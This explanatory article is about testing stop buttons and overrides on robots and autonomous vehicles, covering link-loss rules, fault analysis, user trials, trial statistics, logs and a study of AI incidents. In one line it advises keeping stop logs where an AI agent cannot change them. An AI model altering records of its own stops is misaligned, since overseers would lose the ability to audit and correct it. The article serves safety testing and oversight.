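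The machine also has to stay stopped. In July 2013, an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, with too few hand brakes set to hold it without the air brakes. Perez recounts that firefighters responding to a locomotive fire shut down the engine, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes lost pressure, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Testers should therefore stop a self-driving taxi or delivery robot on the steepest slope it will operate on, cut its power, and check hours later that it hasn't moved.

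### When the radio link drops

A machine that depends on a wireless stop button must stop when it loses the button's signal. Railways had a similar rule by 1898. A small explosive charge on the rail told a driver to stop, and the driver had to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

According to engineers from Sick writing in Control Design, IEC 60204-1 requires wireless control systems to monitor the link, show whether it is working and warn the operator before control is lost. If the link stays down for the interval set in the risk assessment, the machine must stop automatically.

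A short interval stops the machine sooner but causes more false stops. Suppose a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second expects 20 messages a second, and 1% of them go missing at random. If it stops after three missing messages in a row, it will stop needlessly about once every 14 hours. Waiting for a fourth lets it travel another 7.5 centimetres but reduces false stops to about one every 58 days. Real radio links tend to lose messages in bursts, so the manufacturer has to measure the losses where the robot will work.

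A delivery robot that loses its radio link halfway across a road should still finish crossing if its sensors are working, because the stop button on its lid works without the link. Testers should cut the link at awkward moments, such as on a crossing, in a lift or while a humanoid has one foot in the air. They should then restore it and check that the machine doesn't set off again by itself.

### A worked list of faults

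For their mammography robot, Stefanakos and colleagues went through each step of the procedure and asked what would happen if an action was missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong. For a stop request, they identified four faults:

| Fault | Possible causes | Suggested remedies | Hazard rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot misses the request | Speech recognition fails; the screen misses a touch; the manual control is unavailable | Several ways to stop, at least one of them safety-rated and independent of the screen; a light or sound that confirms the request; regular self-tests | High |
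| The robot stops when nobody asked | It mishears a word; someone presses the control by accident | Stricter speech recognition; a guarded or press-and-hold button; confirmation before it resumes | Low |
| The robot stops too slowly | Slow speech processing; a frozen screen; an overloaded system | A high-priority channel with a limit on response time | High |
| Only part of the robot stops | A communication fault; a command that goes to the wrong controller | A check that every motor is off; an independent emergency stop | High |

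Some of these remedies conflict. Stricter speech recognition reduces needless stops but may miss a patient who whispers. Missing a request to stop is more dangerous than stopping needlessly, so the software should stop when in doubt. A guarded or press-and-hold button is a poor choice for patients with reduced upper-body strength.

The team also tightened its requirements so that a stop request must now halt the whole system, cannot be bypassed, and must work whatever state the screen is in. Before moving again, the robot must recheck its planned movement and the patient's posture and readiness. However, the stop requirement still has no maximum response time, which a tester would need to pass or fail the robot.

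Another new requirement, that the arms go into a low-force, low-rigidity posture after an interruption, could itself cause harm. The arms may be holding the patient up at that point, and the same analysis gives a high hazard rating to releasing a patient who still relies on them. The team has already tested the arms on a 50 kg mannequin with force sensors, and could now trigger a stop at every stage to see whether the mannequin slumps.

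The list comes from expert judgement and a model of the procedure. It is a good source of things to test but doesn't show how often any of them happens.

### Trials with people who don't know the machine

Stefanakos and colleagues point out that a patient would encounter their robot only once every three years, so designers can't rely on patients having practice with it. Many people who need to stop a pavement robot will never have touched one. A trial should therefore use people who are new to the machine, without telling them where the control is.

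For a delivery robot, researchers could ask each participant to collect a parcel and then have the robot roll slowly onto a dummy foot. An observer with a separate stop control would end the trial if anything went wrong. Each person can take part only once, because after one press they know where the button is.

The instructions affect what the trial measures. If researchers tell participants to "stop the robot", they learn whether people can find and operate the control. If they say nothing, they also learn whether people decide to use it, which the riders near Boston did not do. Both versions are worth running, with different participants in each. If participants do well only when told to stop the robot, a bigger button probably won't help, but a sign saying they are allowed to use it might.

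| What to measure | How to measure it | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people notice the control | Film where they look, and ask them afterwards | The control is hidden or looks like decoration |
| Time to press | Time from the start of the staged hazard | The control is hard to find, reach or push |
| Wrong control pressed | Record every press, including on the lid release | Two controls look too similar |
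| Accidental presses | Count them over many hours of ordinary use | The control is too exposed |
| What people expected to happen | Ask immediately after the press | The label or the machine's response is misleading |

Trials can easily overlook whether people know that their alarm has been received. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station on the London Underground, and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about 13 of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. Perez reports that the alarm had worked as designed, but nobody told the passengers that staff had received it. Something similar happened at Clapham Common in 2023, when around 100 people left a train on their own. A trial that recorded only whether people pulled the alarm would have counted both cases as successes.

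### How many people a trial needs

Suppose all the participants in a trial stop the machine successfully. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a small group may happen to include nobody who would fail. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

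If 60 people try the override and none fails, the researchers can claim with 95% confidence that at most 5% of similar people would fail. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 people with no failures. The same rule applies to tests of the machine. Ding and colleagues plan 20 to 30 trials of each scenario for their humanoid. If it never failed in a scenario, they could claim only that its failure rate there is at most about 14% after 20 trials, or 10% after 30.

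One failure among 60 people raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 8%. With one failure, the researchers would have needed 93 people to support a limit of 5%. Before the test, they should define a failure, for example as not stopping the robot within ten seconds, and fix the number of participants so that they can't keep adding people until the result looks good enough.

A good control can also fail a small trial. If 2% of people can't use it, there is only a 30% chance that all 60 participants will succeed. A larger trial that allows a few failures is fairer to the manufacturer and no less strict.

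The claim covers only people like those in the trial. If six of the 60 participants are children and all six succeed, the failure rate among children could still be as high as 39%. To make a claim about children, wheelchair users or blind people, the manufacturer needs to test a large enough group of each.

There is also a 95% chance that the slowest of the same 60 people took longer to stop the machine than 95% of similar people would. Designers should use that slowest time, not the average, to calculate how far the machine travels before somebody stops it.

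### Why this doesn't work for hardware failures

User trials provide almost no information about the equipment's hourly failure rate. If 300 people each spend five minutes with a robot, the robot runs for 25 hours. If it has no dangerous failures in that time, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/25, or 0.12 per hour. Performance level d requires a rate below one per million hours, a limit 120,000 times lower.

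Demonstrating level d directly would take 3 million operating hours without a dangerous failure, equivalent to 1,000 robots running day and night for about four months. Engineers therefore calculate the dangerous failure rate from data on the parts. For a contactor, they use the number of operations it typically survives, the share of its failures that are dangerous and how long it will stay in service. A rig that presses the button thousands of times is still useful, but it measures failures per press and can miss corrosion that develops over years.

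### Logs, drills and regular checks

Once machines are in use, the operator should log every press of a stop control. The log should record the press and the machine's response separately, with the time of each, the machine's speed, the reason for the press and who released the stop. Perez recommends keeping essential records where an AI agent can't change them, so stop logs should be kept on a separate recorder.

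Pressing an override button that doesn't work leaves no entry in the log, so the operator has to look for failed uses in complaints, video and calls to staff, and in cases where someone tried a second control right after the first.

Drills can reveal problems that logs would show only after an incident. A supervisor can stage a fault without warning and time how long the operator takes to press the button. Drills for remote staff need a realistic number of simultaneous requests. If Waymo had simulated simultaneous help requests from several hundred cars, it would probably have discovered the queueing problem before the December 2025 power cut.

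Someone also has to press each button regularly to check that it works, and Control Design advises basing the interval on the type of control. Suppose faults that the self-tests miss disable a robot's stop once in a million hours. Such a fault lasts, on average, half the interval between checks, so the chance that the stop is not working at any given moment is the failure rate times half the interval. About one press in 230 would do nothing with yearly checks, compared with one in 2,700 with monthly checks and one in 83,000 with daily checks.

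After a software update, the manufacturer should check the override again and repeat the crash test on the new version. If the stop path is independent of the driving software, most updates don't change it, and the check is quick.

### Figures that should lead to a redesign

An operator should decide in advance which results will require action, because it is tempting to explain away each failure when it happens. The responses below are suggestions.

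| Result in service | Response |
|---|---|
| One press fails to stop the machine | Take every machine with the same part or software version out of use until someone finds the cause |
| The machine takes longer to stop than its designers assumed | Lower its speed at once, then repair or redesign it |
| People fail to use the control more often than the trial suggested | Move or re-mark the control, then repeat the trial |
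| Needless presses keep interrupting work | Add a collar, move the button or make restarting easier |
| Nobody ever presses one machine's button | Test that button |

The third response needs a statistical check, because a few failures may be due to chance. For example, a trial may have supported a failure rate of at most 5%, but four of the next 20 people who need the control can't use it. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of four or more failures would be under 2%. The operator should then redesign the control without waiting for more cases.

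The last row can reveal a broken button that no one has reported. If people press the button on each robot in a fleet twice a month on average, a robot should record about 12 presses in six months. Recording none is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the robot may work on a quiet street.

Counts of misuse also help in evaluating an override. The train company Greater Anglia recorded 219 deliberate false alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. A company that also counts genuine alarms can compare their benefit with the harm caused by misuse.

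If an override fails to stop a machine, the affected machines should return to service only when the fix is in place. After two fatal crashes, for example, the FAA set no date for the Boeing 737 MAX's return and required specific changes to each aircraft before it flew again.

### What 1,213 AI incidents show

Few operators publish such figures, so the broadest evidence is still the study by Perez, which used incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses. Perez excluded 187 incidents because AI was incidental to the harm. Nothing stopped the system in about 80% of the incidents studied, and in 68% of those involving systems that act largely on their own, such as robots and self-driving cars.

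Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the incidents separately. They agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system in 80% of the incidents, but agreed on whether a stop would have been feasible in only 60%. Perez settled the disagreements himself or by rules he had fixed beforehand. He also rechecked 24 incidents, mostly difficult ones, on which the models had agreed, and changed the classification of five, so agreement between two models is weak evidence that both are right.

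The definition of "no stop" matters as much as the coding. The study doesn't count withdrawing a machine after the harm is complete as a stop, so a sudden collision will nearly always count as unstopped. The study also seems to apply this rule unevenly. It counts Uber's suspension of its tests after the Tempe crash as a stop, but not a shopping centre's withdrawal of its security robots within days of one colliding with a child.

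In 64 incidents of physical harm, a stop was possible but absent. The missing element was technical in 51 and legal in 13. But only 24 of the 51 involved vehicles or robots, while 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, such as ones that gave harmful medical advice. Perez did not plan this comparison in advance, and there is no figure for how often the two models agreed on whether a gap was technical or legal.

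A "technical" failure may lie in the sensors rather than in a missing button. One of the examples is a Tesla that drove under a white lorry trailer in 2016 because its cameras didn't distinguish the trailer from the bright sky. Better hazard detection would have started a protective stop. The study therefore supports testing the sensors at least as much as it supports adding buttons.

The database also misses most successes, because there is usually nothing to report when someone presses a button and nobody gets hurt. The share of dangerous situations in which a stop works could therefore be far higher than 20%. Finding the true share would require the operators' own logs, including records of the presses that worked.
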